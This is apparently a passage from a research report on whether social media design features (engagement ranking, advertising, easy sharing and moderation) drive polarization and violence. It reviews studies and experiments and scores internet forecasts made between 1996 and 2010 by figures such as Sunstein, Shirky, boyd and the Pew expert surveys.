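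The effect of moderation is easier to see when a community moves. Reddit banned a forum about the QAnon conspiracy theory and another for mocking fat people, and many members moved to Voat, a similar site with far looser rules. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* reports that the share of toxic comments rose from 21 to 30 percent in the QAnon community and from 29 to 36 percent in the other. Looser rules or anger at the ban may explain the rise. Avalle and colleagues, using a different program, rated only 10 percent of comments in Voat's QAnon forum as toxic, so these percentages should be compared only within the same study.

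In *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, Blumer and Kleinberg (2024) examined nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years and found that individual users' rudeness was not steady. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they used either site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. Wikipedia had no engagement ranking or advertising in either period, so those features on the site itself cannot explain the reversal there. Habits from other platforms might have spread to Wikipedia, or society might have become angrier. On Reddit the rudest users were the most active ones, but on Wikipedia they were the least active, which fits the idea that Wikipedia's rules discourage rude people from staying.

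Recent comparisons also find small differences between platforms, which suggests that a platform's reputation is a poor guide to how its users write. *Unifying Models of Intergroup Hostility in Online Discourse* (2026) looked for six kinds of hostile rhetoric on TikTok, X and Truth Social. Dehumanizing language appeared in 0.57 percent of posts on TikTok, 0.47 percent on X and 0.27 percent on Truth Social, and no platform was worst on every measure. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026) found that three Reddit forums were slightly more toxic on average than Truth Social.

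### Simulated users and controlled rankings

A simulation can change a platform's design while keeping the same users, which comparisons of real platforms cannot do. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 simulated users, whose personalities came from a survey of American voters. A language model decided what each user posted, reposted and followed. Judging by the paper's index of separation, about 92 percent of follows after 10,000 steps were between users of the same party. A tenth of posts received 90 percent of reposts, and more extreme users had slightly more followers.

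The researchers conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm, but their basic version had a crude one. Half of each user's feed came from accounts the user did not follow, and the program favoured posts with many reposts. Their chronological version, which showed recent posts instead, is a clearer test. In that version, the most popular user had 56 followers on average, down from 203, but users still mostly followed members of their own party, and extreme users' advantage grew.

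The division therefore came from the simulated users' choices about whom to follow and what to repost. It is unclear how closely real people resemble these users, since a language model may exaggerate partisan behavior. Extreme users also had only a weak advantage, with a correlation of 0.11, which accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in follower numbers. The simulation measured connections between users, so it cannot show whether anyone came to dislike the other party.

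*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment that tested ranking on 432 Americans. Participants picked one of ten articles about the same event and reported whether they would like or share it. People with extreme views said they would like or share about half of the articles they opened, compared with 30 to 40 percent for moderates and centrists.

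In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's choices changed the list that later participants saw. In the neutral version, each click added one point to an article's popularity, and everyone shared one list. In the other version, a like or share added 100 more points, and left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants had separate lists that depended only on their own group's choices.

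The extra points for likes favour articles that committed people choose. Suppose 12 people open a centrist article and 4 like it, while 10 open an extreme article and 5 like it. The centrist article leads 12 to 10 on clicks alone. With 100 extra points for each like, the extreme article leads 510 to 412, so it moves up the list, where more moderates see and click on it.

In the experiment, left- and right-wing participants clicked about 20 percent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and the extra clicks mostly replaced clicks on centrist articles. Centrist articles had an average position of 2.4 in the neutral list, 3.9 in the left-wing list and 5.5 in the right-wing list.

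The second experiment changed personalization and the reward for engagement together, so only the researchers' simulations separate their effects. These suggest that personalization does more to push the two sides apart. The reward was also far heavier than the 30-to-1 gap between a significant comment and a like in Facebook's 2018 formula, and there were only three independent lists for each topic and version. The experiment is good evidence that engagement ranking can change what people read, but it measured only clicks, so it does not show whether their attitudes would change.

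### Differences between countries

The same platform can have different effects in different countries. Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, gathered 496 studies published up to September 2021. Most found that people who used digital media more also took part in politics more, which the researchers count as good for democracy. But most also linked heavier use to lower trust in institutions, more polarization and more support for populists. The benefits appeared mainly in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, and the harms mainly in Europe and the United States.

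Some of this contrast comes from the definition of damage. In several Asian countries under authoritarian rule, internet access lowered trust in the government, which may be good for democracy. Lower trust counts as corrosive here only if the institutions were legitimate.

Only 24 of the studies could show cause and effect, and two of those help explain the violence in some cases. In Russia, social media increased hate crimes only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that social media helped attackers coordinate. In Europe, right-leaning online media increased far-right votes mainly in the south, while public broadcasting and high journalistic standards seemed to limit the effect in the north.

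The review counts everything from broadband access to Twitter as digital media, so it cannot show which design features caused the harm. It found few studies that reported no effect, perhaps because researchers are less likely to publish them. It also predates the large experiments on Facebook's 2020 feed.

Some of the same researchers later argued that those experiments are not conclusive. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which Facebook let Americans share that they had voted. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw the message and another 280,000 through their friends. A study of individuals alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the effect. They add that switching a platform off need not undo the effects of years of use, as the experiment with X's ranked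 feed also suggested.

Both points are sound, but they only show that a larger effect could exist. Interactions between people can also cancel out an effect, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment across many countries would at least test the national differences directly. Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe*, have run pilots with 894 people in three countries and plan a global experiment.

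### Explanations other than platform design

Americans' ratings of the opposing party were falling long before social media, so platforms cannot have started the decline. Ratings fell by about 0.45 points a year up to 2016 and about 0.63 a year from then to 2024. Platforms might have sped up the decline slightly, but so might Donald Trump's campaigns, and the difference between the two rates could also be noise.

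Cable television is an older possible cause. Karpf describes Markus Prior's argument in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* that nearly everyone learned some politics when television offered little besides the evening news. Cable let people who disliked politics watch something else and let enthusiasts watch more political coverage, which widened the gap in knowledge between them. This helps explain why the most committed followers came to dominate politics, though Prior's evidence is about knowledge, not hostility.

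Karpf also points out that polarization has grown most among politicians, activists and partisan media. Politicians have learned, for example, that making a show of obstruction raises more money than compromising quietly. The internet may have strengthened that incentive by making it easier for distant supporters to follow politicians and donate to them, and none of the five features covers this effect.

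The effects of smartphones are hard to separate from those of platforms by comparing years, because smartphones spread at the same time as ranked feeds and one-click sharing. Smartphones can't be enough on their own to cause harm, since people also read Wikipedia on them. They also don't easily explain the German attacks, because the link between posts and attacks disappeared even when only Facebook was down and people's phones still worked.

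Weak institutions explain much of where violence happened, as in Myanmar and parts of India, but they acted in combination with platforms, which gave false warnings a way to spread.

The economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro compared trends in affective polarization in 12 wealthy democracies over four decades, and their results are the most direct challenge to the idea that platforms caused polarization. Affective polarization rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five countries and fell in six, including Germany. People in all 12 countries used the same large platforms, so the combination of ranking, advertising and one-click sharing is not sufficient to raise affective polarization in a whole country. But polarization might have fallen further without the platforms. Germany also shows that a country's average hostility can decline while a platform contributes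 to attacks by a few people.

### The best-supported combination

The combination of features with the most evidence linking it to harm is easy sharing to large audiences, little effective moderation, and a population that already fears or hates some group. It fits India and Myanmar, and the Russian study supports the role of existing hostility. Engagement ranking can make harm worse by favouring hostile posts, but it is not essential. The percentages below are judgements about how likely each claim is to be true, not calculations.

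| Claim | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sharing at large scale spreads political falsehoods even without ranking | About 95 percent | WhatsApp, and Twitter before 2016 |
| Engagement ranking shows people more hostile or extreme political content than a chronological feed does | About 85 percent | Audits and experiments on X and Bluesky, with mixed results on Facebook |
| Easy sharing, weak moderation and existing hostility together make group violence more likely | About 75 percent | India, Myanmar and Russia, though no experiment can test it |
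| Effective shared rules or moderation reduce the harm | About 75 percent | Moderated Usenet groups, Serbian and Croatian Wikipedia, Reddit and Voat |
| Engagement ranking noticeably raises affective polarization across a country | About 35 percent | Small effects from changing hostile posts, none from switching X's ranked feed on |
| Advertising does political harm by itself, apart from encouraging engagement ranking | About 15 percent | No case separates it from ranking, and calmer feeds did not always reduce use |
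| Platform design is the main cause of the long rise in American polarization | About 5 percent | The rise began decades earlier, and other countries with the same platforms differ |

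## What forecasters said about the internet and politics from 1996 to 2010

Forecasters were arguing about the internet's effect on politics well before Facebook or Twitter launched. The most precise early warning came in 1996, when MIT researchers Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson used a small mathematical model to show that better communication could separate people as well as connect them.

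### The 1996 model

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, a revised version of their conference paper, assume that a person can deal with only a limited number of other people, however many are within reach. They illustrate the limit with AltaVista, a search engine that listed more than 33 million pages and articles in May 1996. Reading what it added in one month would have taken over five years, at ten seconds a page and eight hours a day. They also assume that the internet lets people choose contacts from the whole world instead of just their neighbourhood, and that people prefer contacts who share their interests.

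Their main example has twelve people of three types, four of each. Suppose the types are bakers, butchers and brewers, and that each person starts with one unit of knowledge about their own trade and gains one unit from each of two contacts. A baker in touch with another baker and a butcher has two units of baking, one of butchery and none of brewing, or (2, 1, 0). A butcher in touch with another butcher and a baker has (1, 2, 0). To measure how similar they are, multiply the matching entries, add up the results and divide by the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares:

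similarity = (2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 0) ÷ (√5 × √5) = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

The result is 1 if two people know the same subjects in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no subject in common.

If everyone can reach everyone else, the baker finds two more bakers and ends up with (3, 0, 0), the butcher finds two more butchers and ends up with (0, 3, 0), and the similarity between the two drops to 0. In the researchers' example, the average similarity over all pairs of people falls from 0.77 to 0.27. Twelve people make 66 pairs. The 18 pairs of people of the same type now have a similarity of 1 and the other 48 have a similarity of 0, so the new average is 18 ÷ 66, or 0.27.

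The researchers also calculate an index of separation, which measures how little the groups with access to different subjects overlap. For each pair of subjects, they square the number of people with access to both and divide by the product of the numbers with access to each. They then average the results and subtract the average from 1. If ten of the twelve people have access to each subject and eight have access to any given two, the index is 1 − 64 ÷ 100, or 0.36. In the researchers' example, the index is 0.35 when people have only local contacts and rises to 1 when they can reach everyone, because nobody then has access to two subjects.

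The preference for similar people does not have to be strong. When people with worldwide access reserve one of their two contacts for their own type and choose the other at random, average similarity falls from 0.69 to 0.44 and the index rises from 0.49 to 0.84. A third contact does not help if people use it to meet more of their own type.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson expected tastes to narrow over time, so that someone with a passing interest in politics might become absorbed in a single cause. They also realized that software could select news and advertisements for people without their knowledge or consent, much as a personalized feed does. The political danger they saw was that people in "virtual cliques" would reinforce their biases and become less willing to trust important decisions to anyone with different values.

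They did not claim that this would happen. The same technology reduces separation if people want more variety than their neighbourhood offers. For example, someone in a village where everyone belongs to one church can use the internet to meet people of other faiths. According to the abstract of the later journal version, *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?*, preferences, rather than geography or technology, become the main influence on where communities' boundaries fall.

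Later evidence on preferences is mixed. Regulars in most of Usenet's political groups looked for opponents, which fits the caveat, while Bluesky and Truth Social each attracted mostly one side, which fits the warning. Technology also influenced preferences, since X's ranked feed led some people to follow activists they had not chosen before. The larger gap in the model is that it measures separation, and people who never meet the other side do not necessarily hate it. Much of the hostility that researchers later measured on Twitter came from posts about opponents, whom the model's isolated groups would have no reason to discuss.

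### Faster news between more separate groups

Eight years later, the economics paper *Getting Closer or Drifting Apart?* (Rosenblat and Mobius, 2004) showed that separation can rise and fall at the same time. Its model places people of two types alternately around a circle. Each person starts four projects at a time, such as a conversation or a joint paper. Two are always with the nearest people of the same type. For the other two, the person can work with next-door neighbours of the other type at no communication cost, or accept a communication cost to work with people of the same type further away.

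If each distant project has a probability *p* of being worth the cost, the share of projects that people do with their own type is 0.5 + 0.5*p*. When communication becomes cheaper, *p* rises. If *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the share rises from 60 to 80 percent. Rosenblat and Mobius call this share group separation. They also measure individual separation, the average time news takes to travel from one person to another. Long-distance contacts carry news quickly around the circle, and in a large enough society this outweighs the loss of contact between types, so individual separation falls.

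Rosenblat and Mobius tested the model on economists who wrote papers together between 1969 and 1999. In the 1990s a possible project with a distant American colleague was 30 percent more likely to go ahead than in the 1980s, while a project with a colleague in a dissimilar field was 20 percent less likely. Economists choosing co-authors are very different from voters choosing news, so this is weak evidence about politics, but the distinction is still useful. Rosenblat and Mobius count faster news as a benefit because people hear sooner about job openings and useful inventions. The same contacts can also spread a false rumour, as in India, where people who lived in separate social worlds received the same warning about kidnappers within days.

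### Warnings about advertising, filtering and groups

Most other forecasters didn't use models. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page described their prototype of Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), while they were students at Stanford. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine that sold phone advertisements could justify that result to the companies buying them. They had also seen a major search engine omit an airline's home page from the results for the airline's name, after the airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that name. They concluded that the world needed a competitive search engine that was transparent and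 based in a university.

Google began selling advertisements two years later. Brin and Page had correctly identified an incentive, but they were concerned with the quality of search results and did not mention politics. The harm they described, a page missing from the results because an advertiser would dislike it, also differs from what happened on Facebook, where advertising gave the company a reason to keep people on the site and bring them back.

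Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known warning about filtering in *Republic.com* (2001). He imagined readers of a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper that contained only the topics and opinions its reader had chosen. He argued that a democracy needs citizens who come across material they did not choose and who share some experiences. People who talk only to those who agree with them tend to become more extreme, because they hear mostly arguments for their own side and want the group's approval. Psychologists call this group polarization. Sunstein expected extremism to rise and false information to spread in cascades, as each person took other people's belief as evidence. He proposed remedies including public sites for debate and rules requiring websites to link to opposing views.

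Sunstein was less gloomy than his book's reputation suggests. *Democracy and the Internet* (Sunstein, 2001), an essay from the same summer, opens with the benefits, such as how fast people can look up facts about policy. The book's paperback edition added that the internet was, on balance, good for democracy. The claim was about what could happen, so it is hard to prove wrong.

Critics disputed several steps in the argument. The sociologist Michael Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that people also get common experiences from everyday life, which was not shrinking, and judged the concern reasonable but exaggerated. *Philippic.com* (2002), a hostile review by the legal scholar Dan Hunter, argued that research on group polarization does not imply that the internet makes people extreme. Hunter also found a contradiction between the problem described and the proposed remedy, presumably because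 people who could filter perfectly would also filter out the compulsory links. Some early evidence supported the critics. In a 2001 Pew survey, half of those who took part in online groups said the internet had helped them meet people they would not otherwise have met, and a quarter said it had connected them with people of other racial, ethnic or economic backgrounds.

Later evidence favours the critics on filtering, since showing Facebook users fewer like-minded posts in 2020 did not measurably change their attitudes. The evidence favours Sunstein on cascades of false information, which spread on WhatsApp and Twitter. Sunstein published new versions of the book in 2007 and 2017. *Should It Have Been Called Republic.com 1.5?*, a review of the 2007 edition, criticised it for mentioning few of its critics, although seven scholars had commented on the argument in Boston Review alone. According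 to *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the 2017 edition kept most of the old text and replaced examples about websites and blogs with examples about social media. The argument probably did not depend on a particular design, since it needed so little rewriting for such different technologies.

Clay Shirky, a writer on internet culture, paid much more attention to design. *A Group is its Own Worst Enemy* (Shirky, 2003), a talk to software developers, drew on the psychologist W. R. Bion, who had watched therapy groups avoid the work they had met to do by flirting, worshipping something beyond criticism, or uniting against an enemy. Shirky saw the same habits online, where supporters of free software could spend their time improving it or raging about Microsoft. He said that an enemy makes a group feel close even if the threat is imaginary, so groups often choose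 their most paranoid members as leaders.

Shirky's main example was Communitree, an early computer bulletin board in California that its founders opened to everyone in the 1970s. Boys from a high school filled it with obscene messages. The founders had no means of stopping them, because the boys were using the system exactly as its software allowed, and eventually closed it. From cases like this, Shirky concluded that a large group needs several protections:

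- lasting user names, so that people can remember who behaved badly;
- some cost or delay before newcomers can do everything, the lack of which Shirky thought had helped to kill Usenet;
- power for the members who care most about the group;
- a way to keep conversations small as the service grows.

The website MetaFilter, for example, stopped accepting new members whenever press coverage brought in a crowd. Wikipedia already let its committed volunteers revert edits, and Shirky credited them with keeping it alive through repeated attacks. His forecast was about groups falling apart and made no claim about national politics, but he named weak rules and uncontrolled scale, both of which accompanied harm in the later cases. He did not account for a committed core misusing its power to defend the group, as the administrators of Croatian Wikipedia did when they drove out critics.

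Three years later, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier criticized Wikipedia, and the belief that a crowd is wiser than its members, in the essay "Digital Maoism". Crowds are good at producing a single number, such as a price, when someone else has framed the question, but Lanier thought they wrote bland, unreliable text and could turn into mobs. The essay also criticized websites that ranked links by popularity, because nobody took responsibility for what appeared at the top. Wikipedia was the wrong main example, since a small clique, not a crowd, took over its Croatian edition. The complaint about popularity has held up better. D'Ignazi and colleagues found that rewarding likes within each political group moved extreme articles up the list.

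Of these forecasters, danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft Research, came closest to describing the feeds of the next decade. *Streams of Content, Limited Attention* (boyd, 2010), the text of a November 2009 talk, argues that because anyone can now publish, power belongs to whoever can attract attention, and that people attend to whatever angers, excites or entertains them. Humans evolved to crave fat and sugar because both were rare, and boyd thought they had a similar appetite for violence, sex and humiliating gossip. Easy access to such material could produce the "psychological equivalent of obesity", and boyd expected some people to supply it deliberately to make money.

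In the talk, boyd also described how people can use a social network without seeing its divisions. Some gay men whom boyd interviewed believed that Friendster, an early social network, was a gay dating site, because they saw only other gay men there. Some teenagers thought everyone on MySpace was Christian. The only place boyd saw people encounter unfamiliar groups was Twitter's list of trending topics, and those encounters often went badly. For example, a phrase that began as a joke about language in South Africa looked racist to Americans, and the argument that followed produced little real discussion.

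The business predictions in boyd's talk were mostly wrong. In it, boyd predicted that successful companies would serve small, committed audiences, and doubted that better advertising would pay for social media, because advertisements interrupt conversations. Facebook instead became a network for almost everyone and put advertisements in the stream. The talk's analysis of attention did not depend on these predictions, but someone who accepted the whole talk in 2009 would have expected stimulating posts to do well without expecting the world's largest networks to have a financial reason to rank them highly.

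### The optimists' case

In February 1996, John Perry Barlow, a founder of the online civil liberties group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" to protest a new American law that restricted indecent material on the internet. He told governments that they had no authority online. Users would settle their own conflicts by agreement, he wrote, and anyone could express a belief without being forced into silence or conformity. He hoped the result would be more humane than the world governments had made.

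Early Usenet users had reason to believe this, since custom and local administrators kept order there without government. The declaration did not predict that companies would take over most of the rule-making. It also did not address what would happen when some users wanted to silence others, as the "Serdar Argic" account had already done in a history newsgroup.

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler made a more careful case in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), arguing that critics should compare the internet with the newspapers and television it was replacing, rather than with an ideal debate. A handful of owners controlled the mass media, and most people could only listen. Online, anyone could publish at little cost, and readers could direct one another to the best material by linking to it. In one of Benkler's examples, Sinclair, a company that owned many television stations, planned to broadcast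 a film attacking the Democratic presidential candidate, John Kerry, shortly before the 2004 election. Bloggers organized to press its advertisers to withdraw, and Sinclair changed its plan.

Benkler also answered the fear of fragmentation. He pointed to studies of links, which had found that websites formed clusters around shared interests but that widely read sites connected the clusters, so a good point could travel from a small blog to a national audience. He was also confident that people could produce something valuable together without pay, and Wikipedia, one of his examples, has mostly justified that confidence. His argument was weaker where it assumed that the links people chose would decide what others saw, because on Facebook and YouTube the company's ranking system came to decide much of that. The Sinclair campaign shows only that people can organize quickly, which people with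 worse causes can do too.

### Three surveys of experts

Individual essays can't show what informed people generally expected. The Pew Research Center and Elon University collected wider opinion in a series of surveys, which grew out of an attempt to repeat Pool's study of the telephone, this time for the internet. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports a survey that 1,286 people answered online between September and November 2004. The researchers invited technology experts and social analysts, who passed the invitation to colleagues. About half of the respondents had been online before 1993. Respondents could agree or disagree with each statement about 2014, or challenge its premise or wording.

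| Statement about 2014 | Agreed (percent) | Disagreed | Challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one devastating attack will have hit computer networks or the power grid | 66 | 11 | 7 |
| Surveillance through networked everyday devices will lead to more arrests | 59 | 15 | 8 |
| Groups of zealots in politics and religion, and groups advocating violence, will have grown | 48 | 22 | 11 |
| Civic involvement will have increased substantially | 42 | 29 | 13 |
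| Larger social networks will have raised trust in society | 39 | 20 | 27 |
| Most people will filter out opposing views, which will deepen polarization and block consensus | 32 | 37 | 13 |

The remaining 15 to 19 percent did not answer. Of those who responded to the statement about filtering, 39 percent agreed.

People who rejected that statement gave several reasons. One said that a partisan press was nothing new, since the United States had begun with one. Noshir Contractor, a researcher at the National Science Foundation, thought some people would always want to hear opposing views and the internet would make those views easier to find. B. Keith Fulton, an executive at the telephone company Verizon, expected political discussion to improve as more people gained access to trusted sources, though he said "crazy folk will find crazy folk". Jorge Reina Schement of Penn State University blamed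 polarization on conflicting values, but expected the internet to contribute to it. A Pew study published that October had also found that internet users were not cutting themselves off from opposing arguments.

Other respondents objected to the question itself. It combined the claims that people would filter information, that filtering would polarize debate, and that polarization would make consensus difficult or impossible. Someone who accepted only the first two had no good way to answer. One respondent made this complaint and asked whether Americans had a meaningful consensus in the nineteenth century.

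Respondents agreed more often with the prediction about zealots because they thought the internet would help any scattered group reach a workable size. Many added that this would help quilters and peace activists as much as extremists. One compared the internet to graffiti, because anonymity would let people express opinions they would not dare express face to face. The science writer Fred Hapgood expected the number of zealot groups to grow, but not the number of zealots.

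Together the answers suggest that many experts expected extremists to organize while most people stayed moderate. This fits some later findings well, such as the small, concentrated audiences for extremist videos on YouTube and untrustworthy sources on Facebook. It fits badly with the continued fall in Americans' average thermometer rating of the opposing party, although the internet may have had little to do with that.

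*The Future of the Internet III* reports a survey that Pew Research Center and Elon University ran from late 2007 into early 2008. Of 578 experts, 56 percent disagreed that the internet would significantly advance social tolerance by 2020, and 32 percent agreed. Many who disagreed said that the networks that expose people to other cultures also help spread hate and terrorism. Don Heath, a former president of the Internet Society, expected tolerance to grow within like-minded groups and shrink between the extremes. The computer scientist Jim Horning thought that people would get used to agreement in their online groups and then find their real neighbours harder to tolerate.

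The 56 percent did not all predict a decline, because anyone who expected no change would also have disagreed. But the result is evidence that not all experts were naive. The writer Nicholas Carr went further in his answer to another question in the same survey. He predicted that businesses and governments would monitor and manipulate people on a new scale, and that most people would accept this in return for convenience and lower prices. This was a forecast about the advertising model, although Carr did not connect it to partisan hostility.

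The next survey asked whether the internet would make people more intelligent by 2020. It took its wording from Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and offered two opposite statements. Published accounts give the share who sided against Carr as either 76 or 81 percent, and both are correct. *The Future of the Internet* (Anderson and Rainie, 2010) reports 76 percent for all 895 respondents and 81 percent for the 371 experts among them who had regularly taken part in the surveys. About 72 percent of the other 524 chose the optimistic answer, so the regular experts were somewhat more hopeful than the newcomers.

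Most of the optimists thought people would rely on search engines instead of memory, which would free them to analyse and solve problems. Several compared Google with calculators, which had made people worse at arithmetic without making them stupid. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, agreed that curious readers would benefit but worried about a future in which Google anticipated every desire. Larry Press, of California State University, wrote that changes in emotion and personality would probably be more noticeable than changes in intelligence. The survey had no question about emotion, so it does not show how many others agreed.

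None of the three surveys used a random sample, so their percentages describe only the people who answered.

### What the experts said they had missed

In late 2020 the two organizations revisited eight of their old predictions and interviewed some of the people who had commented on them. The most striking answer came from Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had argued against Carr a decade earlier (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson 2020, *Predicting the Internet*). Cascio had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. Forecasters had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, and by "mind" they meant intelligence. Blogs and search engines supported that view because they helped people find information. Cascio now thought the internet was mainly a medium for interaction, and that Facebook and Twitter demanded attention in a way Google did not.

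Cascio also said that many people in the 2000s had welcomed the way the internet let marginalized groups find one another, but had forgotten that society had pushed some groups to the margins because they were dangerous. The strength of authoritarian and nationalist movements had come as a surprise.

Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had predicted in the 2007–08 survey that the extremes would grow and the middle shrink, was also surprised. Boese had studied online arguments for a doctoral thesis in 1998 and had seen groups withdraw to agree among themselves, then return to fight outsiders with more confidence. But Boese had thought this behaviour needed the distance of online life and would not spread into face-to-face politics. Boese blamed cable television, especially Fox News, for much of that spread, and pointed out that feeds personalized by algorithms were not yet a powerful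 force in 2007 and 2008. Facebook's News Feed already existed, but it had far fewer users and lacked the ranking formulas that later drew criticism.

These recollections date from the weeks around a bitter presidential election, and hindsight bias may have affected them. The admissions of error are less suspect than Carr's remark, in the same collection, that research had broadly supported his own argument. Cascio's claim that emotion was not on most forecasters' minds also needs qualifying, because Shirky had described how groups bond over enemies in 2003, and boyd had described the pull of anger two weeks before the 2010 survey opened. The people running the surveys had also chosen to ask about intelligence, and a forecast can fail because nobody asked the right question, even when some respondents could have helped.

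### How the forecasts score

A forecast helps a designer if it describes how the harm will come about, names a feature the designer could change, and states an outcome and a date that anyone can check later. The table applies these tests using later evidence. The verdicts on the first test are matters of judgement.

| Forecast | Mechanism | Feature named | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996 | Partly right: some people sorted themselves, others sought opponents | Search and filtering | Separate communities and less trust; partly happened | None |
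| Barlow, 1996 | Right for small groups, wrong at scale | Freedom from government | A more humane society; too vague to check | None |
| Brin and Page, 1998 | A real incentive, but a different one from Facebook's | Advertising | Biased search results; not political | None |
| Sunstein, 2001 | Weak on filtering, good on cascades of falsehood | Personal filtering | More extremism; no amount given | None |
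| Shirky, 2003 | Good | Scale, few rules, no barriers to entry | Groups collapse or unite against enemies; not national | None |
| Lanier, 2006 | Mostly wrong on Wikipedia, fairly good on popularity | Anonymous joint authorship, popularity rankings | Mobs and poor judgement; vague | None |
| Benkler, 2006 | Good for Wikipedia, weaker once companies ranked posts | Cheap publishing and linking | Better debate than under mass media; hard to check | None |
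| boyd, 2009 | Good | Streams of posts competing for attention | Social division and worse content; no amount given | None |
| 2004 survey, filtering (32 percent agreed) | Weak | Filtering | Polarization rose, but probably not for this reason | 2014 |
| 2004 survey, zealots (48 percent agreed) | Good | Online personal networks | Unclear, since no one has a reliable count | 2014 |
| 2004 survey, attack (66 percent agreed) | Plausible | Dependence on networks | Did not happen in the United States in time | 2014 |
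| 2008 survey, tolerance (32 percent agreed) | Weak | Exposure to other people | Mixed, with acceptance of gay marriage rising alongside partisan hostility | 2020 |
| 2010 survey, intelligence (76 percent agreed) | Disputed | Access to information | No agreed measure | 2020 |

The prediction that most experts accepted in 2004 failed most clearly. Hackers first caused a blackout by attacking a power grid in December 2015, but that was in Ukraine and a year too late. The zealots statement is harder to judge. Vogels and colleagues cite a Southern Poverty Law Center count of more than 1,000 American hate groups in early 2019, but, as Hapgood's distinction implies, this count does not measure how many people belong to them.

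Only the surveys gave dates, and the researchers who wrote the survey statements chose them. These statements explained mechanisms poorly, partly because each combined several claims. The essays explained mechanisms much better, but they gave no dates or amounts, so their claims could never be shown wrong. A reader of Sunstein in 2004 could not have worked out whether to expect partisan hostility to rise by one point or twenty on the feeling thermometer.

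Shirky and boyd were the most accurate about mechanisms, and both reasoned from how people had already behaved. Shirky drew on about 25 years of online groups, and boyd had interviewed users of social networks. Barlow and Sunstein reasoned mainly from what the technology would allow people to do, such as speak freely or filter information perfectly, and were less accurate about what people would choose to do with it. Brin and Page reasoned from who would pay, as the best forecasters of the telephone had done, but applied this reasoning only to search.

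The warnings were also mostly about the wrong places. The writers generally worried that Americans who already had courts, newspapers and other sources of news would read too narrowly or argue too bitterly. None of them described anything like the killings in India.

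## What a careful forecaster could have known in 1999, 2004 and 2010

Most warnings published between 1996 and 2010 gave no dates or amounts, but a careful reader could have combined them with other evidence to work out rough odds. Here, the odds for each year are based only on studies published by the end of that year. For example, the 2004 odds exclude a Pew report that 32 million Americans read blogs, because it came out in January 2005.

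The harm that critics later blamed on Facebook required five steps:

1. Most adults in some large democracy join a network where they can pass messages to one another.
2. Advertising pays for the network.
3. The network ranks posts by predicted engagement.
4. Hostile political posts gain from the ranking.
5. Partisan hostility, political violence or belief in falsehoods measurably rises, or trust in legitimate institutions measurably falls.

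### 1999

In 1999 the internet was growing quickly, but few people used it for social networking. SixDegrees, a site where members listed their friends, had opened two years earlier. The evidence on how online companies would be funded was mixed, since Yahoo earned most of its revenue from advertising and AOL earned most of its from subscriptions.

No major service ranked posts by predicted engagement. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson had foreseen automatic news selection, but they gave no reason why a company would favour hostile news. Nobody had measured whether hostile Usenet articles generally drew more replies than friendly ones.

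A forecaster had evidence on political effects from laboratory experiments in which people watched campaign advertisements. A forecaster also had the example of Rwanda, where the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide. Nobody had yet estimated how many of the killings would have happened without the broadcasts.

### 2004

By mid-2004, 63 million Americans were using the internet to follow politics, up from 30 million in March 2000, according to Pew figures cited in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election* (Adamic and Glance, 2005). Google's stock market listing that August showed that a company could earn almost all its revenue from online advertising. But Facebook was still a student directory without a feed, so a forecaster could only have guessed that platforms would rank posts by engagement.

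The 2004 presidential campaign showed that political attacks could spread well online, and that bloggers could also expose a news organization's mistakes. Bloggers linked to a video attacking John Kerry in late July and kept its accusations alive until Kerry answered them in late August, which drew mainstream press coverage. In September, bloggers challenged memos that CBS News had used in a story about George W. Bush's military service, and its anchor Dan Rather apologized.

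Sunstein's argument about filtering was still mostly untested. A member of a team testing it noted in Crooked Timber's *Cross-ideological conversations among bloggers* (2005) that *Republic.com* offered no systematic evidence. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had argued in early 2004 that bloggers were unlikely to separate into isolated camps because they constantly commented on one another, even if only to disagree.

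Research on older media was growing, and not all of it found harm. One economist had concluded that the spread of radio between 1920 and 1940 raised voter turnout in the United States. But in December 2003 a United Nations tribunal had convicted two of RTLM's founders of genocide, accepting that broadcasting could contribute to mass killing.

### New evidence on blogs, popularity and biased news

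Four relevant studies became public between 2005 and 2010. In February 2005, Adamic and Glance listed 1,494 political blogs, about half liberal and half conservative, and recorded the links on their front pages. Of those links, 91 percent went to blogs on the same side. Ethan Zuckerman described early results from the team that included the Crooked Timber writer, which also showed that each side linked mostly to itself.

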